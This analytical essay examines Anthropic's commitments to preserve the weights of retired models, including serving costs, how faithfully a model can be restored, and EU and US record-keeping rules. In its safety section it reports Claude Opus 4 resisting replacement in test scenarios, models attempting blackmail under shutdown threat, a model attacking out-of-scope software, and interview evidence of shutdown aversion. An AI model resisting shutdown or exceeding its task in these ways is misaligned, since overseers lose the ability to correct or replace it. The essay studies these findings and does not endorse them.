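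Anthropic did not commit to acting on the preferences a model expresses in its interview. Mowshowitz thinks this is reasonable, since nobody can sensibly promise to honour preferences they haven't heard yet. He suggests that after a few interviews Anthropic could identify decisions where it would accept any of several options, and promise to follow the model's preference there. Anthropic promised to preserve the interview transcripts and its analysis of them, but did not promise to publish either.

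Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights includes no outside check. An auditor could check fairly cheaply if Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of each model's weights at release. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing a single number in the file changes the code. Years later, the auditor could compute the hash again, and a match would show that Anthropic still had the original file intact. It would not prove that Anthropic had used that file to serve customers.

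The time limit is a larger weakness. If Anthropic failed or another company bought it, the promise might end just when the weights were most at risk. Mowshowitz proposes that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that event and keep them until they are safe to release.

The wording also leaves some models out. Nobody has defined "significant" internal use, and the words "moving forward" seem to exclude internal models from before November 2025. Developers sometimes train a model for an experiment and publish the results without releasing or deploying it. A finding about such a model can depend on weights that Anthropic has not promised to keep.

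### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic has gone beyond its promise to keep model weights by keeping one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to use. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, the first retirement to go through its full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying subscribers can still use the model on claude.ai, and others can apply to use it through the API. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers, inside and outside the company, found its character unusual and worth studying. It was also Anthropic's most aligned model when it came out in March 2024.

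In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Opus 3 would write an essay a week for at least three months. Staff would review the essays and post them unedited, and would rarely refuse to publish one. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* complained that the line between philosophical caution and marketing was getting blurrier. That is a fair criticism of the blog. The blog does not preserve a baseline, because the essays are new text written under prompts that Anthropic planned to keep varying.

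Access through the API is much more useful for research. Someone who published a finding about Opus 3 in 2024, or who doubts one, can apply to run the same model on the original prompts or corrected ones. Anthropic says it intends to grant access liberally, but it has not said what criteria it will use or how long access will last. Applicants therefore face some of the uncertainty researchers faced with Codex in 2023.

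It is also unclear how long this arrangement will last, or whether it still works in full. Anthropic announced the access in late February 2026 and seems not to have confirmed it since. Its list of models gave Opus 3 as retired in December and mentioned no exception, so a researcher who consulted only the list would conclude that the model was unavailable.

Anthropic said in the same announcement that it was not committing to do the same for every later model. Between February and November 2026 it retired seven more models, including Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and it seems to have announced no similar access for any of them.

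A petition, *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5*, asked for continued access to that model on the website and the API. The petitioners mainly argued that keeping the model matters if Anthropic's research on it does. Anthropic's researchers had identified 171 "emotion vectors" inside the model, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts and affect what it writes. The access the petitioners wanted would not be enough to check this research, because customers can see a model's answers but not its internal activity. Checking the vectors would require Anthropic's help or the weights, which Anthropic has promised to store.

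### Does the cost rise with the number of models?

Anthropic's explanation for retiring models is that the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available "scales roughly linearly" with their number. It has published no figures. A simple formula shows which costs could behave this way:

yearly cost = N × (R + U) + Q

N is the number of models in service. For each model, R is the cost of keeping enough chips ready to run it, and U is the cost of maintaining its software and safeguards. Q is the cost of the extra chips needed when requests exceed what the minimum sets of chips for the N models can handle. Storage costs are left out because they are small.

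R and U rise with each model, so Anthropic's claim is plausible for both. Q depends mainly on how many requests customers send and how expensive each model is to run. If a customer moves from an old model to a new one of similar size, Anthropic still has to answer that customer's requests.

Suppose a server group, the smallest set of chips that can run a given model, can handle 100 requests at once. If two models of the same size each receive 30 requests at once, serving both takes two groups, with most of their capacity unused. If everyone moved to one model, a single group could handle all 60 requests. If the two models instead receive 3,030 and 2,030 requests, they need 31 and 21 groups separately, or 51 together. Retiring one model saves one group in both cases, which is half the chips in the first case and less than 2% in the second.

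Tessera and Janus (2025), the founders of Anima Labs, a research group that opposes withdrawing models, reject the cost argument in *On Deprecations*. They use "deprecation" to mean the end of public access. They argue that a provider can adjust the number of chips to match demand, so most of the cost lies in maintaining software and managing complexity. Anima Labs also points out that when Anthropic withdrew the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model was in high demand on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and was ahead of many newer models there. Anima Labs concludes that retiring it did not save money.

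The evidence from OpenRouter makes it unlikely that Sonnet's chips were sitting idle, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic gained from retiring the model. When a company is short of chips, those earning money with an old model might earn more with a new one, or handle peaks in demand for it. In its documentation, Anthropic says it retires models to make capacity available for new releases, which fits this explanation better than a simple wish to cut spending.

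A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* questioned the claim that costs rise steadily with each model kept running, since OpenAI had about 100 models in its API. A catalogue that large is consistent with the claim, because a cost can rise steadily and still be affordable. Many of those models may also be small, or be versions that share the same software.

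Maintenance is the hardest cost to estimate. Engineers have to keep an old model working as the company replaces chips, patches security holes and changes the API. They also have to connect it to current safety filters or keep the old filters working beside it. Mowshowitz lists this continuing work and the cost of having a model ready on request, and says he doesn't know the total even to the nearest order of magnitude. He still thinks continued access to the major models is worth paying for, perhaps at a higher price and with slower service.

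Anthropic seems to have cut back on the work of keeping a model running before the model's final day. In late November 2026, its documentation warned that deprecated models were likely to be less reliable than active ones. An evaluator rushing to finish a test during the notice period may therefore have had more failed requests than usual. The warning was gone by early December.

### An example with a trillion weights

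Anthropic does not publish the size of its models or what it pays to run them, so the following example uses a hypothetical model and assumed round prices. The model has a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, so the file takes up 2 TB.

For a model to answer quickly, its weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. If each chip has 192 GB of memory, 11 chips can hold the file. Servers often come with eight chips each, so the company uses two servers, for a total of 16 chips. That leaves about 1 TB of memory for the text of users' conversations and the intermediate results.

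Assume that storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, that the company keeps three copies in case one fails, and that a chip costs $4 an hour.

| How the developer keeps the model | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stores three copies | 3 × 2 TB × $25 × 12 months | $1,800 |
| Runs one server group all year | 16 chips × $4 × 8,760 hours | About $561,000 |
| Runs the same group one day a week | 16 chips × $4 × 24 hours × 52 weeks | About $80,000 |

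Storing a model's weights costs about one three-hundredth as much as keeping the model constantly in service. Even if storage cost ten times as much as assumed and chips cost a tenth as much, constant service would still cost three times as much as storage. A shortage of chips is therefore no reason to delete a model's weights.

Running the model one day a week reduces the cost of chips by about six-sevenths, provided that the company can use them for something else on the other days. Loading 2 TB of weights at 10 GB a second takes a little over three minutes, though starting and checking the whole service would take longer. The schedule would have to suit the tests researchers want to repeat, and a typical successful run on AISI's simulated company network lasted nearly two days. Running the model for two consecutive days every fortnight would allow time for such a run and cost the same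 as one day a week.

At this level of use, maintenance could easily cost more than the chips. If an engineer costs the company $400,000 a year, a quarter of their time would add $100,000. This supports Tessera and Janus's view that most of the cost is in the software, at least for a model that few people need. Opening an old model less often also saves less than the table suggests, because engineers have to keep it working anyway.

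By early December 2026 Anthropic had retired 20 dated models. If each were as large as the one in the example, keeping a group of 16 chips always ready for every model would take 320 chips and cost about $11 million a year. Three groups, or 48 chips, could run each model one day a week for about $1.7 million a year. The actual number of chips and their cost might be lower, since some of the early models were probably smaller. Maintenance could add more than $1 million, unless engineers could maintain several models together.

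On these assumptions, scarcity rules out fast public access to every old model at all hours, if the developer needs the chips for new ones. It doesn't rule out storing the weights, and it is a weak reason to refuse on-request access on fixed days. Researchers could book time, wait in a queue and pay part of the cost. A full day on the example's server group costs about $1,500, which several teams could share. (Publishing the weights would cost the developer little to run, but raises the questions about misuse and trade secrets that came up with GPT-4o.)

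Anima Labs suggests letting customers pay in advance for dedicated capacity on Amazon Bedrock, which can start a copy of the model from a stored image when somebody buys capacity. This would move most of the cost from Anthropic to those customers. It would suit a well-funded laboratory better than a university group, and the chips would be unavailable for newer models while a customer had them reserved.

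The group and another organisation, Upward Spiral, have also offered to help form a foundation that would look after retired models while protecting developers' trade secrets. A foundation could outlast Anthropic, which would address the time limit in the company's promise. But someone could also steal the weights from the foundation, so it would need security close to Anthropic's.

### Restoring a model from its weights

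Making sure that a restored model behaves as it did before may be expensive. Anthropic kept Opus 3 running instead of restoring it from storage years later, so that case doesn't demonstrate this expense.

To use stored weights, engineers also need the code that specifies how the model computes with them, the table used to split text into the pieces the model was trained on, and the exact format that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A mistake in the format may make the answers slightly worse without causing an error, and an evaluator could mistake this for a weakness of the original model.

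Running a model on different hardware can also change its answers. Chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding. Running a large model involves an enormous number of additions, and a new kind of chip may do them in a different order.

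These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when two possible continuations are almost equally probable. If the original system gave one word a probability of 30.01% and another 29.99%, a small rounding difference could reverse their order. The restored model would then choose the other word even at temperature 0, and everything after it might differ. A company may also have served the model with its weights rounded to fewer bits than in the stored file, to save memory. An exact restoration would have to repeat that rounding.

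Some of the behaviour that users saw came from the system prompt, filters, search tools and memory features around the model, not from its weights. A retired model restored from its weights alone might comply with requests that the original service had blocked, which would make a safety test misleading. Anthropic has committed to keep the weights, the interview transcripts and its own analysis, but the commitment doesn't mention the filters, system prompts or serving software.

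The evaluator's own software also affects results. GPT-4o's time horizon fell when METR changed its testing program. If METR had also restored the model from storage at that point, it would have been hard to tell which change caused the drop.

A developer could prepare to restore a retired model by running a few thousand varied prompts many times before retirement and storing the answers with the weights, the filters and a working copy of the software. After restoring the model, engineers would run the prompts again. The text may not be identical, but the rates of correct answers, refusals and other measured behaviour should agree within the variation between the original runs. For a safety test, engineers should compare the service with and without its filters. The developer would pay for this preparation only once, and would do it while the model is still running and the people who know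 it are still available.

### Claude Opus 4 and the safety argument

Anthropic's safety reason for the commitments concerns what a model might do if its context indicates that the company is about to replace it, and is unrelated to reproducing results. The main example comes from fictional scenarios in which Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before release. When the scenario involved taking the model offline and replacing it, Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, such as making its case to people. When the scenario left it no such option, it sometimes took harmful actions that Anthropic describes as "concerning misaligned behaviors".

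The scenarios were artificial and restricted Opus 4's options. They show that the model could act this way under such pressure, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have qualified its account of how willing the model was, even in extreme circumstances, but agreed that such behaviour could happen. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, cites a broader Anthropic study from 2025, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which leading models in simulated companies attempted blackmail when threatened with shutdown. In some scenarios, their actions would have led to a person's death.

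Anthropic's main remedy is to train models to respond better to these situations, but it also hopes to make replacement itself less threatening. A model that has learned that the company keeps the weights of retired models and asks for their views may have less reason to resist being replaced. Mowshowitz argues that future models will learn from text about how companies treated earlier ones, so a record of keeping promises could affect how they act in many situations besides shutdown.

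The promise can reduce a model's resistance to being replaced only if it appears in the model's training or prompt and the model treats it as credible. Storage also has to be relevant to whatever causes the resistance, which is doubtful for Opus 4. The model objected more strongly when its replacement had different values, and keeping the old weights does not change how the replacement will behave.

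Evaluators could test the remedy by giving a model the same scenario in two versions, one stating that the company will keep its weights and one omitting this, and comparing how often it acts harmfully. A third version could promise continued public access. Anthropic reported no such comparison with its commitments. Now that it has retired Opus 4, the model in the main example, outsiders can no longer run the experiment on that model through Anthropic's own service.

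Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, accepts the research and consumer reasons for keeping weights but thinks the safety reason is misguided. He argues that if people adopt a policy because an AI might otherwise do something dangerous, they should never have developed and deployed that AI. He also worries about organising society around not provoking machines.

This is a strong objection to relying on the promise as a safeguard. A company that expected a model to attack people over its retirement should keep the model out of service, whatever it has promised about the weights. It is a weaker objection to making the promise, because storage is cheap and there are other good reasons to make it. The objection would matter much more if Anthropic kept an expensive service running, or gave a model wider powers, mainly because it feared how the model would react.

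### Anima Labs' interviews

Anima Labs makes a broader case against retirement. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay of 20 November written on the group's behalf, Starlight (2026) mainly claims that many older Claude models were strongly averse to being withdrawn. The essay opens with a passage by Claude Opus 4 that describes "a tightening. A pulling-back" at the thought of ending. Starlight calls the essay unfinished and says it may not represent the views of the group's founders exactly, because they did not review the published version.

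The group's data come from Still Alive, an archive of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models. Anima Labs says that all the Claude models current at the time preferred to continue and were averse to ending, and that this held across interviewers with radically different dispositions. Starlight adds that newer models are significantly less averse than older ones, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them.

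A collection of this size is much better evidence than a few striking conversations. It shows that these models consistently expressed the aversion in the kinds of interview Anima Labs held. The group has a declared position on the question, but it has released much of its raw material, so people who disagree can read the answers themselves. Anima Labs also reasonably warns that reducing complex behaviour to a few numbers too early can mislead. Still, a claim that newer models are "significantly" less averse than older ones needs a measure that others can apply to both.

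Training is a simpler explanation for the trend than psychological damage. Anthropic says it addresses shutdown resistance partly by training models to relate to replacement more positively. If that training works even slightly, newer models will express less aversion in interviews, whether or not they have any experiences. Training could also explain the older models' answers. They learned from human writing in which people fear death and fictional machines beg not to be switched off, so a question about being shut down may prompt similar text.

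Willison takes this sceptical view further, describing current models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" and arguing that they know nothing about their own development, use or deployment. Janus replied that the training data contains plenty of relevant information, and Mowshowitz added that an interviewer can tell a model whatever it doesn't know. Both replies have some force, but if the model's view depends on what it has just been told, the interviewer's choice of what to tell it can shape the answer.

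Several people whom Mowshowitz quotes did not trust Sonnet 3.6's neutral answers in the pilot, because the model had been far more expressive in their own conversations with it. Janus thought that it tended to give neutral answers on uncomfortable topics, and that it developed a strong preference for continuing only once it was involved with a person or a project. Others wanted trusted outsiders to conduct some of the interviews. Mowshowitz supported collecting a wider range of conversations, but he saw no reason to assume that the model's behavior with outsiders was more genuine than its behavior with Anthropic.

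Anthropic acknowledges that context, including how far the model trusts the company, can bias the answers. Later models have made the problem harder. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz observed that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. He later warned in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that evaluators of model welfare can easily fool themselves, since a different setting might change the responses considerably.

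How a model responds to retirement matters for safety whether or not models have feelings. Tessera and Janus argue that training a model not to express a drive for self-preservation makes that drive harder to test for. A newer model that calmly accepts retirement in an interview may have lost the tendency to resist it, or may only have stopped talking about it. Evaluators can look for the difference by giving the model realistic opportunities to avoid replacement and seeing what it does.

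Comparing the generations would require running the same tests on older models. Sceptics can reread Anima Labs' interviews with Opus 4, but they can't use Anthropic's service to repeat them with a neutral interviewer, different background information or a scenario that doesn't reward sounding distressed. Researchers may still be able to run such tests on Opus 3 by requesting access. If Anthropic offered the same access to Opus 4, the company and its critics could test their explanations.

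Tessera and Janus do not think that storing weights answers their objection. They point out that being able to bring a model back is not a promise to do so, and that if nobody ever does, the model is in practice permanently withdrawn. They also argue that relationships and communities built around a model dissolve while it is away. For research, the first argument is partly right. A team that needs a model this year gains nothing from a copy that Anthropic might make available in 2040. Still, storing a model instead of deleting it means that researchers could later use it to answer questions nobody has thought of yet.

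The second argument depends on whether a model has interests of its own, which the interviews can't settle. Mowshowitz's advice in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* doesn't require an answer. He recommends dealing with the easier parts of the deprecation problem because doing so would earn a lot of goodwill at a modest cost. Access for researchers is probably one of those parts, since it would be worth having even if every expression of distress turned out to be imitation.

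### A model too dangerous to keep

Haggstrom's main argument against the promise concerns a case that Anthropic's announcement doesn't discuss. He imagines that, about a year after the announcement, Anthropic discovers that a deployed model has extremely dangerous abilities that nobody noticed in testing, such as helping to build biological weapons or improving itself. Anthropic would have to shut the model down quickly. If it kept the weights, an outside group could steal them, or the model or a related one might find a way to copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that it should not have made the promise if the case is plausible.

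A reader of his post suggested keeping the dangerous model on computers with no network connection, so that safety researchers could study how its abilities arose, and permanently deleting it after a fixed period. This would reduce the risk of theft but make access much harder, because researchers would have to work inside the facility. Anthropic would have to change its commitment to allow the deletion, since the commitment makes no exception for dangerous models.

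A narrow exception for dangerous models seems better than an absolute promise to keep model weights. Anthropic could state in advance what kind of danger would justify deletion, have outside experts confirm the danger, and keep the transcripts and test results that were safe to store. Without such a procedure, a company could call a model dangerous to destroy embarrassing evidence. Even with one, evaluators would lose the ability to rerun the deleted model, but they would know why and have time to finish the most important tests first.

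## What laws and codes require developers to keep or replace

Anthropic's promise is voluntary, so the company can add an exception or abandon it. The European Union, California and New York require developers of the most capable models to keep certain records, but none requires them to store a retired model's weights or keep the model running.

### Ten years of documents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Most providers must write technical documentation for these models. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

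A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, though signing it doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. An introduction on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gives o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

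Every signatory, however advanced its models, must document them and update the documents when a model changes. It must keep earlier versions of the documents until ten years after it placed the model on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the final text. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the ten years ran from the model's withdrawal. For Claude Opus 4.1, which lasted a year, the change would move the end of this period from August 2036 to August 2035. For a model that stays in service for three years, as the first GPT-4 snapshot did, the period ends three years earlier than under the draft.

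The documents describe the model's design, size, training and data. The draft also called for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash if the developer distributes the files, or a web address if it only sells access. A web address doesn't identify the model's weights, so it would not help an investigator in 2034 decide whether a stored file is the model customers used.

Researchers have no right to see any of these documents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request them for itself or for national authorities. Companies that build on a model can see some of them. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the rest.

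### Test records

Developers of the most advanced models must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. When they report an incident, they must analyse its cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

Before a model goes on sale, its developer sends the AI Office a report explaining how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to show behaviour that is uncommon but still serious. In AISI's September test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked software outside its task in 6.3% of runs. If a developer's own test had the same rate, the chance that none of five random transcripts contained an attack would be:

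0.937⁵ = 72%

Samwald and colleagues partly deal with this by requiring developers to add any transcript that matters to understanding a risk, and to supply a larger random sample if the AI Office later asks for one. A developer that deleted its outputs would struggle to meet such a request after retiring the model, so the rule gives developers a reason to keep them.

The chapter also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A developer can demonstrate this by using a publicly available API, among other ways. But that API may stop serving the model a year later, and the chapter doesn't require the result to stay reproducible after that.

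### Access for evaluators and for the Commission

The code gives outside evaluators fairly generous terms while a model is on the market. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. It must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers who sought access to Codex in 2023 had no published criteria, and applicants for access to Claude Opus 3 still don't know Anthropic's criteria.

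The code treats this access as part of post-market monitoring, which ends with "the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". It gives evaluators no right to finish tests that are still running on that day.

The code also allows developers to delete weights. Signatories must protect a model against theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them, so deleting them ends the expense of protection. But the security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Many of the oldest retired models probably meet this condition, so their developers have one less reason to delete them.

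Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check that its provider follows the Act or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can demand access for itself and for experts it appoints. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows this to include the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

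Article 92 doesn't require the model to still be on sale, so the Commission could plausibly demand access to a retired model if the provider still had the weights. The Commission can specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so the provider might have to rebuild a working service. But Article 92 doesn't require providers to keep the weights in case the Commission asks, and researchers can't use the power to pursue their own questions.

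A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the enforcement powers begin in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for those on the market before August 2025. Claude Opus 4 is in the older group, and Anthropic will have retired it more than a year before the powers apply to it.

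### Judging a new model against an older one

The EU code gives developers a reason to keep some old models, because it lets developers show that a new model is safe by comparing it with an earlier one. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If this holds for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its safety report every six months.

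The comparison has five steps, and the developer makes it separately for each risk, such as cyberattacks.

1. The developer chooses a reference model. This model must either have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. There must also be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.
2. The developer shows that it knows the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well enough. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
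3. It checks that the new model doesn't create a materially different way for the harm to happen.
4. It runs both models on short, up-to-date benchmarks. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, though the developer may ignore small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
5. It looks for other differences that could make the new model more dangerous, such as weaker safeguards or a greater tendency to cause harm.

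*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the medium one, it doesn't have to repeat all the work. This seems sensible, since a weaker model from the same family should usually be able to do less damage.

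The fifth step matters because the fourth step's benchmarks mainly measure ability, and a weaker model can still be more prone to attack targets outside its task. But the fifth step covers only known differences, so a developer that never compared the two models' behavior could miss this difference.

#### If the reference model has been retired

A reference model keeps its status after its developer retires it, because none of the conditions requires it to be on sale. A developer that has stored the weights can still run new tests on it privately. But if a company retired a reference model in 2026 and deleted its weights, it couldn't run newer benchmarks on that model to compare it with a new one in 2028.

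| Benchmark for cyberattacks | Reference model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 version | 48% | 45% |
| 2028 version | Not tested | 30% |

The new model looks slightly less dangerous on the 2026 version of the benchmark. But the code requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art, and the 2026 version may have turned out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did. The company has no score for the reference model on the 2028 version to compare with the new model's 30%. It can run the test if it kept the reference model's weights. Otherwise, it has to choose another reference model or give up the exemption.

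Developers could also need the old weights to defend an exemption they already have. If researchers discovered a way of prompting that made the new model far better at hacking, the company would want to know whether the old reference model had the same hidden ability. If it did, the new model may be no more dangerous than the reference model, but the reference model may have been less safe than the company thought. When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

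A developer probably can't avoid the problem by using each new model as the reference for the next, because a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that qualified through a comparison has skipped parts of it. Each new model would therefore have to be compared with a fully assessed model or one released before the code. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are old enough to qualify, but Anthropic has retired Opus 4, and Google planned to stop serving Gemini 2.5 Pro at the beginning of December.

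Outsiders are less able than the developer to check that the new model is as safe as the reference model. The exemption removes the duty to give outside evaluators special access to the new model, and retirement removes public access to the reference model. Anyone can still test the new model through the ordinary service, but they can't test the reference model for comparison. The AI Office could investigate the new model, but it isn't clear that it could also demand access to the reference model under Article 92.

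Much of this gap would close if developers had to keep the weights of a reference model for as long as an exemption depends on that model. The duty would be small, since the developer chooses which model to rely on, and it would end when the developer completed a full assessment of the newer model.

### California and New York

California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't require them to keep weights, transcripts or a working copy of the model.

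An earlier, more demanding version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, they also had to have a yearly independent audit and keep the report for the same period.

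New York's amended RAISE Act drops the requirement that developers keep replicable test records. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, S. 8828, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the whole 2025 text and replaces it from 1 January 2027. The new text also drops the audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

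As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the amendments bring New York's law into line with California's. The testing clause may therefore have been removed because California had no equivalent, rather than because anyone objected to it specifically. Hochul's complaint has some merit when applied to this clause, since developers could reasonably disagree about how much detail an outsider needs to repeat a test. The legislature could instead have listed the required details, starting with the model snapshot, the prompts, the scaffold and the scoring rules.

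Even the original clause covered only the testing procedure, so a developer could have deleted a model's weights and still complied. The clause would have helped evaluators repeat an old test on a new model, as METR and AISI do whenever they extend a comparison.

The remaining rule in New York, which California also has, requires a developer that redacts a document to keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule is hard to enforce because failing to keep that information isn't among the violations for which New York can seek penalties. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. California's penalties, up to $1 million per violation, cover the same four failures.

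The rule about frameworks offers one way to make a voluntary promise enforceable. If Anthropic wrote its commitment to preserve weights into the safety framework it must publish, breaking the commitment could lead to a penalty in both states. Anthropic could still remove the commitment later, but in New York it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's law also removes one possible obstacle to research access. Under the New York State Senate's text, making a model available mainly for evaluation doesn't count as "deploying" it, so letting evaluators use a retired model would probably not count as a new release or require a new report. The state office in charge of the law can add reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps restore some of the lost detail about tests this way, but it is very unlikely to have the power to order a developer to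 bring back an old model.

### The voluntary guidance from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to advising organisations to keep old models. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends having procedures for taking AI systems out of use without increasing risks.

In an accompanying playbook, NIST warns against deleting models indiscriminately, because an organisation may need them for a later legal, regulatory or security investigation. It suggests setting rules for where and how long to store decommissioned models and related material, and keeping them in the same inventory as active models. It also advises organisations to consider users' concerns, other systems that depend on the model, and migration to a replacement.

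NIST's advice is good for preserving a baseline, since the "related material" it covers can include the scaffold, filters and system prompts that a restored model would need. But NIST wrote it to help organisations manage their own risks, and doesn't suggest that outsiders should be able to use the stored model. An organisation that ignores the advice faces no penalty from NIST.

### What each rule requires

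| Rule | What the developer must keep or provide | For how long | Who may see or use it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, documentation | Earlier versions of the documents | 10 years from market placement | Authorities through the AI Office; companies building on the model see part | As for Article 92, if the developer has also breached the Act |
| EU code, test records | Descriptions and results of evaluations | 10 years from market placement | AI Office | Same |
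| EU code, incident records | Information about serious incidents | 5 years | AI Office and national authorities | Same |
| EU code, evaluators' access | The model itself, with and without most safeguards | Until retirement | Evaluators chosen under published criteria | Same |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Access on demand, including to weights | No period given | The Commission and its experts | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
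| California, SB 53 | Unredacted information behind published documents | 5 years | Not stated | $1 million per violation, but failing to keep it isn't listed |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unredacted information behind published documents | 5 years | Not stated | $1 million, then $3 million, with the same gap |
| NIST framework | Nothing; it suggests storing old models | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | None |

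The deleted New York rule covered a model's service life plus five years. For a model in service for 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, it would have required a little over six years, less than the EU's ten.

A lawsuit may also require a company to preserve a model as evidence, as could happen with GPT-4o, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to check a published result.

### CrowdTangle and the EU's objection

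The clearest attempt to make a technology company replace a research tool involved CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016. Journalists and researchers used it to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which were spreading. In March 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would close the tool on 14 August.

On 30 April the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of its concerns was that Meta was withdrawing CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement. People monitoring June's European Parliament elections for disinformation relied on CrowdTangle's live displays. The Commission gave Meta five working days to explain what it would do.

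The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is publicly visible on the platform, in real time where technically possible, for research on serious risks to society in the EU. The platforms must also assess and reduce such risks themselves, including risks to elections. The Act doesn't mention CrowdTangle or forbid a company to close a tool, but a platform that closes one must still provide the required access some other way.

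Meta responded by adding a public live display to CrowdTangle for each of the EU's 27 countries. These displays covered the elections and disappeared when Meta closed the tool in August as planned. Two days later, the Commission asked Meta for more information about how researchers would get data from then on.

#### The substitute

Meta's substitute was the Meta Content Library, launched in 2023. It offered some data that CrowdTangle hadn't, including comments and view counts. Researchers objected mainly to the conditions of access. They had to apply through an outside academic body and wait for approval, and most commercial news organisations weren't eligible. Users could export only limited data and had to do much of their analysis inside a controlled environment. A newsroom that had used CrowdTangle to follow a rumour on the day it spread could lose that ability.

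The dispute was therefore about whether the substitute did the same job for the same people. Meta could fairly reply that stricter access protected its users' privacy. But many journalists use sensitive data responsibly, so privacy is a better reason to control how people handle the data than to exclude a whole profession.

In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had breached their duty to give researchers adequate access to public data. It objected to burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Companies can respond to a preliminary finding or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public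 data.

Nearly 18 months passed between the Commission's first objection and its preliminary finding, and CrowdTangle was closed for 14 of them. Claude Opus 4.1 was in service for 12 months. If a regulator opened a case on the day a developer released such a model and worked at the same pace, the model would be out of service before the preliminary finding.

### Would a replacement duty work for models?

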